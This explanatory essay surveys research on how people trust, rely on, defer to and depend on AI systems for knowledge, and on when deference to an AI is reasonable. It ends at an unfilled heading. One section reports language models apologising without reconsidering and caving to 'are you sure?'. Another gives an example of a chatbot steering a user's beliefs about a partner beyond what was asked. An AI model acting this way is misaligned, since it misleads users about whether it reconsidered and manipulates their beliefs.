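# Classifying how people rely on AI systems for knowledge, and whether trust and dependence can be detected from their behaviour

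## What do trust, reliance, deference, verification and dependence mean?

People now ask AI systems questions that they used to put to a search engine, a colleague or a doctor. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose on almost any subject. Some users check the answers, others use only parts of them or accept them as given, and a few may become unable to manage without the AI. Researchers in human–computer interaction, education and philosophy have tried to classify and measure these habits, and more recently to detect them from records of what users do.

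"Epistemic" means "concerning knowledge". An epistemic relationship is how a person and an AI system relate to each other as sources and judges of knowledge in a given activity. For *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma interviewed academics about AI in their research and teaching. They similarly describe how humans and AI are positioned in relation to knowledge. The relationship can differ between activities, as when a doctor corrects an assistant on dosages but takes its word on tax law.

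Suppose four people ask the same assistant whether they can take two medicines together. It correctly answers yes, and all four take both tablets. Ruth, a retired nurse, already knew the answer. Daniel read the section on interactions in the leaflet from the packet before taking anything. Ines has no opinion on the pharmacology, but she has good evidence that this assistant is reliable on questions of this kind. Karl cannot judge either the answer or the assistant. An onlooker who saw only the question, the answer and the tablets being taken could not tell the four people apart.

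### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the act of using a system's output in what one believes, decides or does. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will serve one's goal in a situation where it could fail to do so. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies this distinction to automation such as autopilots and factory controllers, and describes people trusting and relying on it too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until they ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

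Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these meanings using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as circumstances allow. In this framework, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", and trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour. Anyone who infers trust directly from behaviour will therefore attribute the effects of these other causes to trust.

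Ines trusts the assistant and relies on it. Karl relies on it, but we can't tell whether he trusts it; he may have used it only because his head hurt and the pharmacy had closed. Lee and See hold that trust is relevant only when a person depends on the other party for something, so it would not apply to Ruth, who had nothing at stake in the answer.

People's trust in a source does not always match how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought well of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, and they thought poorly of AI systems but used them constantly. One called AI terrible at maths but said it was the only option at two in the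 morning. Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in such settings. Eight interviews are too few to establish this, especially since the students reported their reliance and nobody observed it, but they do illustrate that the two can diverge. Experimental evidence points the same way, though less consistently. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, cites one study in which assertive wording raised people's reliance on an AI system without raising their trust, and another that found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance.

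Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. The paper *Trust Us* models the two definitions together as stages, in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and then forms the intention. *Rel-A.I* (2024), an experimental method for testing how a language model's expressions of confidence affect users, follows a philosophical tradition that treats trust as a special case of reliance involving variable mental states. It measures only reliance, because reliance is observable. None of these researchers claims to observe trust directly.

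### Deference and verification

A person defers when they accept an output because the system gave it, without judging its content themselves. Ines and Karl both defer, but Daniel comes to believe the same thing without deferring.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two ways of taking an authority's word. The user can let the output replace their own reasons for or against the claim, or add it to those reasons and weigh them together. Lange calls both deference, but only replacement is deference in the strict sense given above. His medical example shows why the difference matters. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of a diagnostic system's verdict, without knowing which features the system used, is left with no grounds she can state. A colleague who treats the same verdict as one more finding still has her own view, and may have good reason to override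 the system.

Researchers use the term "deference" loosely. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) say that professionals defer when they treat generated claims as inputs into their own reasoning. That is closer to plain reliance, and by that definition Daniel defers too.

Verification is testing an output against one's own knowledge, the task material or another source before using it. Daniel verified with the leaflet. Ruth could verify in her head, perhaps too quickly to notice she was doing it. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 mostly young and technically trained chatbot users, measured verification by agreement with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it." About two thirds agreed. When asked what they always verify, 68% named factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.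 These are self-reported habits, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as double-checking. Pyae lists regenerating the answer and asking the system to explain itself among the quick checks open to a chatbot user. Either may reveal that an answer is muddled, but both rely on the system being checked, as Daniel would have done if he had typed "are you sure?" instead of reading the leaflet.

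### Dependence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that dependence is the normal condition of anyone who knows much, although the word suggests a weakness. He begins with things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and life is too short.

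Instead, he is in the position of a person B who has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe that *p*. B's reasons are evidence that A knows what she is talking about, but not evidence for *p* itself, since the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. Such a chain of reasons must end with someone who holds the evidence for *p*.

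B may lack more than time. He may also lack the competence to carry out the inquiry, perhaps permanently, and may be unable to assess the evidence that A's inquiry produced, or even to understand it. Hardwig, who reports struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, says he could not understand the evidence for relativity. He still calls beliefs held on this basis rational, because otherwise we would have to say that most beliefs in any complex culture are irrational, and that people become less rational as their culture comes to know more.

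Hardwig accepts that B can check up on A by asking other experts, but denies that this restores B's independence: "I have only extended and refined this reliance." The same applies to Daniel. His check was real, because the leaflet might have contradicted the assistant, but he did not test the medicines. He took the word of the people who wrote the leaflet, who had taken the word of others.

Experts depend on other people for knowledge just as laypeople do. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, based on isolating and measuring 47 events. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group, which analysed about a third of the data, spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something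 without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual member does.

So dependence is not in itself a fault, and the layperson's usual duty, on this account, is to defer. What Hardwig does require is some reason to think that the source has done the inquiry. He grants that where a person has no way of finding out who the experts are, rational deference becomes impossible. Ines and Karl fall on opposite sides of that line. Neither can assess the pharmacology; she has reasons for listening to this source and he has none. (Whether an AI system can stand in the expert's place at all, and on what conditions, is a further question.)

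Dependence on a particular AI system is narrower than dependence on experts in general. A person depends on a system in this sense if they need it to reach or judge a belief and could not do so if it were unavailable or wrong. Hardwig's patient can go to another doctor. If Ines has a pharmacist's phone number, she depends on experts but not on the assistant. Karl does depend on the assistant, because he would be stuck if it went offline and would have no protection if it were wrong.

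*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines a belief as dependent on an AI system only if the system's output was a non-trivial cause of the person adopting it. Ruth's belief doesn't qualify, because the assistant agreed with her and changed nothing. The condition concerns where a belief came from, not what the person could have managed alone, so Daniel might meet it because the assistant gave him the idea, even if he was still capable of starting from the leaflet. People can also meet the condition without noticing. They may wrongly feel that they made up their own minds, so asking them may not settle whether a belief depends on AI.

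### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

If the assistant had been wrong, accepting its answer would usually be called overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines this as accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Most experimenters use only the first part of the definition, accepting incorrect outputs, because they need only an answer key to measure it. Some also require that the person would have done better alone.

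By that standard none of the four overrelied, Karl included, because the answer happened to be correct. But the 2025 paper uses a different criterion in its count of real incidents, for which three language models labelled 1,339 entries from a public database of AI failures. There, overreliance meant relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Karl overrelied by that criterion, though he came to no harm. A figure for overreliance therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was defined by the outcome or by the person's behaviour.

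Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because one can tell the difference. That ability matters because, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but is merely complying. The opposite failure, rejecting correct advice, is called underreliance.

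This definition conflicts with Hardwig's view. Ines could not pick out the assistant's rare mistake, so a study using the definition would count her reliance as inappropriate, yet she is doing what Hardwig thinks a rational layperson should do. The conflict comes from two different but sensible aims. The experimenters want the human to add something to the machine, ideally so that the pair outperforms either one alone, while Hardwig wanted to know what it is reasonable to believe.

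### What a record contains

Researchers who study how people use AI outside the laboratory mostly work from interaction logs and transcripts. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of actions such as clicking, scrolling, copying and typing. A transcript is the text of a conversation between a user and an AI system. Together, these records can show what the user asked, what the system answered, how much time passed and which sentence the user pasted into a document.

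A researcher can learn little from this about the four people with the tablets. Daniel did his check on paper at a kitchen table, and it left no record. Ruth's training and the evidence Ines has seen left none either. The researcher has to infer why someone accepted an answer, what they believed about the system, and what they could have done without it. This is hard because, as Karnatak and colleagues note, a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence or because cues in the interface encouraged acceptance.

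Some researchers base their classifications closely on what users say. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, has a coding rule for statements in which users place the AI above themselves. The rule counts "I trust your judgment over mine", but not carrying out the AI's suggestion, which it classes as behaviour, or repeated thanks, which it classes as politeness. The paper rates dependency on a separate scale, defined by the user's ability to function independently and by distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable. This definition is sensible but hard to apply to transcripts, which only record times when the AI was available.

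Experimenters can collect evidence that ordinary usage records lack. They can ask for an initial answer, which the person gives before seeing the AI's output. Ruth's would immediately show how she was using the AI. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a step-by-step procedure that leaves room for an initial answer. Experimenters can also add a seeded error, a deliberate mistake in the output, to see whether the person catches it. Pal and colleagues, for example, built known student misconceptions into half of their explanations. In a withdrawal test, experimenters take the AI away and measure what the person can still do.

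People want to infer trust and dependence from behaviour for different reasons. Researchers need to find out whether a remedy for overreliance, such as making users commit to a view before they see the AI's, changes how people judge or only how often they click "accept". For developers, the 2025 paper on overreliance argues that measuring it should become central to the research and deployment of language models. Teachers would like to know which students are learning, and *Constructing Epistemic AI Literacy* (2026), a study of students programming with an AI system, codes their exchanges for outsourcing, explanation seeking and verification seeking, among other strategies. Employers whose staff use these systems for clinical, legal or hiring decisions need to know whether the person who signed a document judged its content.

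Some researchers would also have systems act on the inference automatically. Pal and colleagues propose educational systems that detect when a student's repeated use of AI signals a fear of asking people, and respond by making the AI less accessible or steering the student towards human help. This may be kind if the detector is right, but if it mistakes a student like Ines for one like Karl, it takes a good source away from someone who had good reason to use it.

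## What kinds of epistemic relationship between users and AI have been proposed?

A program that steers students like Karl away from AI, and leaves students like Ines alone, needs categories to put them in. Researchers have proposed several sets of categories since 2025, and one from 1997 is still in use. To be usable for detection, a set must specify whether it sorts people, tasks or single episodes. Its categories must either exclude one another or work as separate scales, so that one person can score high on more than one. Two coders who read the same case independently should usually agree, because a program trained on inconsistent labels will learn the inconsistency. Each category also needs an observable sign, or at least a test, that distinguishes it from the others.

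### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's choice to switch an automatic system on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor the system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting the system or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Lee and See adopt these terms, under which the crew of the *Royal Majesty* are an example of misuse and the paper-mill operators an example of disuse.

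Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms. An alarm might catch 99% of real faults and sound in only 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 10,000 meets a real fault, operators will still hear about a hundred false alarms for each true one. They will soon, and reasonably, ignore it. The designer made the mistake by setting the alarm without considering how rare the fault was. An observer who recorded only the operators' behaviour would still classify it as disuse.

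Classifying someone's reliance as misuse or disuse requires knowing how much reliance would have been right. These labels also leave out why the person relied. Ines and Karl took the same tablets on the same advice, so either both cases were misuse or neither was. They differed in how they related to the assistant as a source of knowledge, which the scheme doesn't record.

### Yang and Ma's five types

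In the preprint *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Yang and Ma argue that earlier typologies of AI roles often overlook how AI changes users' own role as contributors to knowledge. To classify these relationships, they used two independently collected datasets of semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but follows the conversation, with a total of 31 academics from various disciplines and regions. They developed a codebook, refined it as they went through the material, and looked for patterns that recurred in both datasets. The recurrence makes it less likely that the types are a product of one set of interview questions, but it is not an independent test because both datasets were used to develop the codebook.

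The codebook has five parts. Three, the epistemic attributes, describe the relationship: assessment perspective (how the person judges the AI), trust type, and human epistemic status (how the person stands as a knower). The other two, activities and metaphors, are analytic devices that help the researcher understand it. A hypothetical academic who calls the AI an intern probably expects to correct its work, unlike one who calls it an oracle.

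The study's two abstracts list five types of relationship but do not define them or specify the values each attribute can take. If the names have their ordinary meanings, Nora, an imaginary historian of the grain trade, might pass through all five in a week.

On Monday the historian reads a merchant's letters without the AI, because she thinks historians should interpret their own sources. This would be Epistemic Abstention. Parasuraman and Riley's closest term is disuse, but it applies only if the AI would have improved her reading, which she disputes.

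When a researcher studying the grain trade has an AI put eighty footnotes into a journal's house style, the relationship is Instrumental Reliance. She uses the output but doesn't base any of her beliefs about the grain trade on it.

In Contingent Delegation, a user gives an AI work that bears on knowledge, subject to conditions. For example, Nora reads Dutch slowly, so she asks an AI to summarise forty Dutch articles. She uses the summaries only to decide which articles to read in full, and she checks five summaries against the originals. If one of the five is inaccurate, she will stop using the summaries.

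On Thursday Nora argues with the AI for an hour about why prices fell in a particular year, and ends up with an explanation that was in neither her first question nor the AI's first answer. Co-agency Collaboration seems the right name for this, but it is hard to say what makes it more than a long conversation. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026), an account of "epistemic partnership" in education, distinguishes partnership from interactivity. One of its conditions is that the exchange affects authorship, accountability and whether others accept the resulting claims as legitimate. By that standard, Nora's conversation is a partnership only if someone now has reason to ask whose explanation it is and who is accountable if it is wrong, regardless of how long they talked.

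On Friday Nora doubts that her price series is long enough for the regression she plans. The AI tells her it is, and she drops the doubt without checking. This is Authority Displacement, because a judgement that was hers to make has passed to the AI. She defers in the strict sense, but she also gives up her standing to judge the question. Karl had no such standing to lose, because he knew nothing about pharmacology. He is therefore hard to place among the five types, even though he is the most dependent of the four people with the tablets. Ines comes closest to Contingent Delegation, because she trusts the AI only on questions of a certain kind.

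The typology rests on three attributes, which need not rise and fall together. Someone may trust an AI a great deal and still be the better judge of its answers. Giving each user a single score would be convenient for anyone building a detector, but it would make sense only if the attributes did rise and fall together. The published abstract lists Abstention first and Authority Displacement last, and readers could take this order as a scale of increasing AI authority. The preprint had put Abstention at the end.

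Interviews with 31 academics can show that people describe their dealings with AI in these ways, but not how common each type is or whether the list applies outside universities, to people whose work doesn't train them to assess sources. Authority Displacement is especially hard to identify through interviews, because people who have stopped judging for themselves may not be able to report it reliably.

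### What the user hands over

Some newer schemes classify reliance by which parts of the work the person keeps. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) study student essays, which have no answer key against which to score each acceptance of AI output as right or wrong. They describe each way of working by how much of the planning, monitoring and evaluating the writer keeps, and how much of the writing passes to the AI. From these two quantities and existing theories of learning, they derive four kinds of reliance. In strategic reliance, the student directs the AI towards their own goal and evaluates its output. In instrumental reliance, the student hands over limited surface tasks but keeps the argument. In dialogic reliance, the student goes back and forth with the AI as a conversation partner but remains the author of the result. In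 dependent reliance, the student outsources everything, including the ideas.

Hossain and Nawmi wrote 20 questionnaire items to measure the four kinds, surveyed 382 undergraduates at one American university and interviewed 14. They then compared six statistical models of how the answers group together. The evidence favoured five factors instead of four, because strategic reliance split into deliberate use and critical evaluation. The five-factor model fit acceptably but not closely, scoring .92 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly ask for at least .90. Hossain and Nawmi compare their scale with a 2025 scale by Hou and colleagues, who had found a similar division between "reflective" and "cautious" use among students at an Asian university who were solving problems instead of writing essays. Both teams found that using AI purposefully and checking its output are separate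 habits, so a carefully worded prompt is weak evidence that its author will examine the answer.

Critical evaluation and dependent reliance also emerged as distinct factors, so a student who rarely checks the AI's answers has not necessarily outsourced her essay. "Dependent" here describes how much work a student hands over, not what she could do without the AI. A fluent writer with three deadlines may outsource an essay she could have written herself. Hossain and Nawmi distinguish dependent reliance from AI dependence as a psychological disposition, which other researchers measure by emotional dependence and loss of control.

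Guingrich and colleagues also describe belief offloading, which they define as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They contrast it with ordinary cognitive offloading, such as keeping passwords in a file, where the stored information doesn't commit anyone to anything. Their definition has three conditions. The first is the causal condition they use for dependence. The second is that the person then reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is that the belief lasts and continues to guide what the person thinks and does in other settings.

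In one example from Guingrich and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. The chatbot drafts the message, which is cognitive offloading, but also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate. The user, who had asked only for help with wording, comes to believe that the partner does not respect them, starts an argument, and interprets later events in the same light. Guingrich and colleagues picture beliefs as a network in which a change to a central belief spreads to its neighbours, so the user's new belief can lead to others.

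They separate belief offloading from belief delegation, in which someone has the AI research a question but keeps the final say on what to believe. Nora's Dutch summaries were delegation in this sense. They also distinguish intentional from unintentional offloading, and assisted offloading, where the user questions and refines what the AI offers, from automated offloading, where the user accepts a settled conclusion at face value. In their account, offloading may stay with one belief or spread through the network.

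Guingrich and colleagues say that an event counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets all three conditions, but later allow that the first two may be enough and that the third marks the point at which offloading becomes stable. They also describe offloading as a matter of degree. A researcher who requires all three conditions has to follow people for weeks, while one who accepts the first two can count an episode the same day and will find many more. The paper is conceptual, with no data, so nobody yet knows how much the two counts would differ.

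### How the AI responds to disagreement

What users can learn by questioning an AI depends on how it responds. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) classify these responses in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They define a model's epistemic authority as its claim to knowledge, to competence or to the right to advise.

The researchers first distinguished six kinds of user objection. A user can say that the answer is false, that it is baseless, that its reasoning is flawed, or that it contradicts established views. If the model has given advice, the user can also say that the model is unqualified to give it or that the advice could do harm. The researchers prepared 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and religion, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. They paired each question with the objections that suited it, wording each objection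 mildly, moderately and strongly, which made 2,310 scenarios. They ran fourteen models through every scenario and collected 32,340 replies to objections.

A language model then labelled every reply on four layers:

- what became of the original claim (maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced)
- where authority now lay (with the model, with an outside expert or source, or with the user)
- how the reply handled the disagreement socially (validating the user, staying neutral or resisting)
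- what support it offered (a bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority or named evidence)

The models' politeness had little to do with whether they changed their claims. They validated the user in 85% of replies and maintained their claim in 65%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of these maintained the claim, compared with 68% of the others. An apology is therefore a poor sign that the model has reconsidered. Maintaining the claim was often correct, at least on questions of fact, where about 96% of first answers were right. Alnasser and colleagues see a danger that users will mistake the apology for a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. They did not observe this, because they used templates in place of users.

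Models can also make the opposite mistake and change their answers too readily. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. Whether the model keeps or changes its answer, a user who checks it by objecting learns little about whether it is true.

Models also differ so much that the same user habit will produce different transcripts. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A transcript in which the user always prevails may therefore come from a confident user or from a model that gives in easily. Newer systems have surpassed most of the fourteen models, so these figures will go out of date sooner than the categories, but this problem for detection remains.

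In some fields, AI replies direct users toward a different relationship, in which an outside expert or source is the authority. After an objection to health advice, 57% of the models' replies did this, as did 49% for legal advice, compared with 6% across all factual questions. These replies often recommended a doctor or lawyer. Referrals to an outside authority were much less common in politics and religion, which are arguably as consequential but have no obvious professional to recommend.

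### People, tasks or episodes?

Nora's week shows why Yang and Ma's types should not be read as types of people. Yang and Ma themselves say that epistemic relationships are contingent and depend on the practice in question, and they argue against fixed metaphors such as "tool" or "partner". If they are right, a label describes a person's relationship with AI in a particular activity, and has to be reassessed when the activity changes.

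*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, concludes that dependence on AI was "neither uniform nor fixed". In interviews, two students linked greater reliance, or thinking less for themselves, to deadline pressure. Another described learning through step-by-step questioning but said in the same interview that AI had made them lazier. Lin (2025) proposes three ways of dividing authority between people and AI in scientific research, called Directed, Contributory and Partnership, and likewise argues that a working relationship can move back and forth among them.

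Guingrich and colleagues classify events, each concerning one belief. Hossain and Nawmi's questionnaire describes a student's habits across all her academic writing, which is closer to classifying people, though only for one kind of work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) classifies settings. It uses "assistive trust" for settings where a programmer remains the main decision-maker and "delegated trust" for those where an AI agent has the job of changing code or running tools itself. A company can apply that distinction by checking what the agent has permission to do. But the permissions show what the programmer's employer allows, and she may not trust the agent at all.

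The reply that relationships shift with the task is convincing, but it makes predictions hard to test, because any failure can be attributed to a change of activity. To avoid that, researchers have to define in advance where one activity ends and the next begins. On Thursday, for example, while Nora was arguing about prices, she also had the AI translate two letters and check a date. That hour could count as one relationship or three, depending on where researchers draw the boundaries.

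The most defensible way to describe a person with the typology is probably a profile showing the share of her activities that fall under each type. A profile can show that Nora defers on statistics and nowhere else. Labelling her simply as a deferential or an independent user would be inaccurate.

### Overlap between types and agreement between coders

Most of these categories can overlap. Guingrich and colleagues state that their modes may occur together in a single interaction. Hossain and Nawmi score every student on each scale, so a student can score high on both dialogic and dependent reliance. Yang and Ma's Contingent Delegation and Instrumental Reliance also overlap, although their names suggest separate categories. For example, Nora gave the AI a clerical task, her footnotes, but she was relying on its judgement once it had to decide which of two editions she meant.

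How serious the overlap is depends on how often independent coders disagree. The abstracts of Yang and Ma's study give no figure for agreement. Omitting one is common in interview research, where many researchers regard coding as interpretation that improves through discussion. The omission does not count against the types as descriptions, but anyone training a detector on them would first need to measure agreement.

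Alnasser and colleagues measured agreement by having two expert annotators label the same 100 replies independently. The annotators agreed on 77.5% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They almost always agreed on whether a reply contained an apology (0.91). They agreed far less on what happened to the claim (0.54), mainly because they drew the line between keeping a claim and softening it in different places. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into "kept" and "dropped", kappa rose to 0.67.

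In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a user had shared private matters and 82.4% of decisions about emotional dependence on the AI, before resolving their disagreements. Corrected for chance, though, agreement was slightly higher on dependence (0.79 against 0.71). Coders can therefore sometimes judge a relationship about as consistently as they identify a disclosure. This can't be assumed for Yang and Ma's types, because most of their distinctions are closer to judging how far someone has yielded than to spotting an apology. Alnasser's annotators also all saw the complete exchange, whereas someone coding a user's relationship to an AI sees only part of what the user did.

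### Signs in behaviour

None of the schemes for the user's side includes a tested behavioural marker. Guingrich and colleagues list as a question for future research whether anything measurable predicts that a belief someone has taken from an AI will last. Hossain and Nawmi rely on what students report. The scale by Hou and colleagues comes closest to a marker with "thoughtless use", which consists of copying the task into the AI and adopting its output without major changes. An interaction log could show both behaviours, but it would look the same for a student who had read the output closely and found nothing to change.

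We can only guess which behaviours would indicate each of Yang and Ma's five types. Abstention leaves no record, so it can't be distinguished from using a different AI or never having thought of using one. Instrumental Reliance should show up as short requests for clerical work, and it is probably the easiest type to recognise because the request contains most of the relevant information. In Contingent Delegation, the user's conditions are mostly unstated, and the user may check the answers elsewhere, such as in a library. Long exchanges with many revisions would fit Co-agency Collaboration, but they also occur when a user repeatedly tries to get a table right.

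Authority Displacement is the type that teachers and employers would most like to detect, and the hardest to see. It occurs when a person does not make a judgement that they would otherwise have made. On Friday Nora doubted her price series before she asked her question, but she did not type the doubt. If she had never doubted it, the log would contain the same question, answer and regression. Karnatak and colleagues add that deference can be informed, uninformed or misinformed, depending on whether the user had good grounds for it, none or misleading ones. Even if displacement were known to have occurred, it could therefore still be unclear whether it was a mistake.

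## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI system?

To decide whether Nora made a mistake on Friday, we need a standard for when deference is reasonable, and that standard can't be whether the AI turned out to be right. If her price series was long enough after all, she lost nothing by dropping her doubt, but she would have dropped it just as readily if the AI had been wrong. If a statistician had checked forty of the AI's earlier answers to questions like hers and found them all sound, dropping the doubt would have been sensible, even if the AI happened to be wrong that day. She does the same thing in both cases but on different grounds, and experiments that score acceptance against an answer key don't record those grounds. Philosophers have long argued over when a person should take an expert's word, and some now apply the argument to AI.

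### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange takes his definition of an epistemic authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for someone who correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help them reach a goal, such as true belief about drug interactions, because it is in a much better position than they are. A pharmacist is therefore an authority on the two tablets for Karl, but hardly for Ruth.

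Rico Hauswald considered whether AI can be an epistemic authority in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), and Lange draws on him in arguing that some systems can. The kind of account Lange attributes to Hauswald defines an authority by its function, so the source must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. A rival account also requires an authority to hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, which would probably exclude AI. Lange rejects this account because some AI systems already seem to function as authorities.

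That will convince only readers who share his impression of what the systems do. It also assumes that the systems outperform experts, and the evidence for this has often been weak. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies in which medical AI appeared to beat clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of the studies had a design that could support the claim, though most of the studies reviewed concerned an earlier generation of systems.

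In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower. They are responding to other scholars, who had argued that a highly accurate system has expertise and that people are therefore obliged to rely on its predictions. If they are right, accuracy alone obliges nobody to believe a system, but it may still be sensible to do so. For example, a parent reasonably trusts a thermometer over a hand on the child's forehead, even though nobody thinks the thermometer has expertise.

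### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

A person who recognises an authority still has to decide what to do with their own view. Lange distinguishes two ways of taking an authority's word. The person can replace their own reasons with it, which is known as preemption, or weigh it together with those reasons, which is known as the total evidence view. Linda Zagzebski, writing about human authorities, defends preemption, while her opponents defend the total evidence view.

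The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an AI system answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user alone answers 700 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 320 questions, and the system is right on 285 of those. A user who always follows the system scores 950. One who sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, can expect to score 825, so giving weight to her own opinion makes her less accurate. But if she could recognise the 35 questions that only she gets right, she would score 985. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether users can tell when they know something that the system has missed.

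Lange thinks they sometimes can, and he takes three objections to preemption from the debate about human experts. The first is that an authority may overlook something the layperson knows. He argues that AI makes this worse, because a strong record leads users to assume that the system has already allowed for whatever they know. The second is that preemption can keep people deferring to bad authorities, since they have set aside the reasons that might have made them suspicious. Human experts can reveal their unreliability by contradicting themselves or breaching their field's methods, whereas AI systems, according to Lange, show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is no longer true of chatbots, which often hedge and apologise, but these signs are unreliable. Alnasser and colleagues found that most of the apologetic replies kept the disputed claim. The third objection is that the user gives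 up her own grounds and may get none in return, as in Lange's example of the doctor.

Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view with a default. The user defers to a recognised authority unless one of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

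If one of the conditions does hold, the user withholds deference or reconsiders it. In most cases this has the same result as preemption. A defender of Zagzebski could probably accept the first three conditions, because the user can apply them without having an opinion on the question itself. The real difference is the fourth, under which a patient who realizes she didn't tell the system she has only one kidney may weigh that fact herself or tell the system and ask again.

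Lange claims three advantages for this view. Experts will keep their skills because they have to watch for the four conditions. Human oversight is justified on grounds of accuracy, because somebody has to notice when a condition holds. Distrust of an unproven system is rational, though critics might have attributed it to a dislike of new technology. Lange offers no data for his prediction about skills, and a radiologist who agrees with the system 99 times in 100 gets little practice at disagreeing.

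He sets a high bar for recognising a system as an authority. The system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, a procedure for checking that the accuracy lasts, and a way for users to detect that a condition applies. He concludes that few current systems qualify, though narrow medical imaging tools can come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general-purpose chatbot has trouble meeting even the first requirement, because it has no single domain. Laypeople also have to weigh evidence when they choose an authority and then, on Zagzebski's view, stop weighing it when they believe what the authority tells them. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) treats this tension as a separate challenge.

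### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers object that an AI system is the wrong kind of thing to trust, because people trust only someone who could betray them and merely rely on tools such as clocks and calculators. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that if language models cannot take responsibility, they cannot be epistemic authorities. Testimony, or learning from what others tell us, raises a similar problem. According to the thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. The thesis criticises writers such as Hauswald for revising the old concepts to suit AI, arguing that the revisions do little to settle the important questions.

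Lack and colleagues compare chatbots with household machines. If a coffee machine set for seven o'clock worked only half the time, its owner would soon stop counting on it. The owner of a washing machine can just as easily check its estimated finish time against a clock. A chatbot's reliability varies from one question to the next, and many of its answers are never tested in a way the user would notice.

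If trust is simply the expectation that a system will serve one's goal, Ines can trust an assistant much as she trusts a clock, and a good part of the dispute is about what "trust" means. The rest is about responsibility. A pharmacist who gives Ines bad advice may have to answer for it, and he knows this, which is part of her reason to believe him. She has no such reason to believe the assistant, so she has to rely entirely on evidence that it is reliable.

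### Informed, uninformed and misinformed deference

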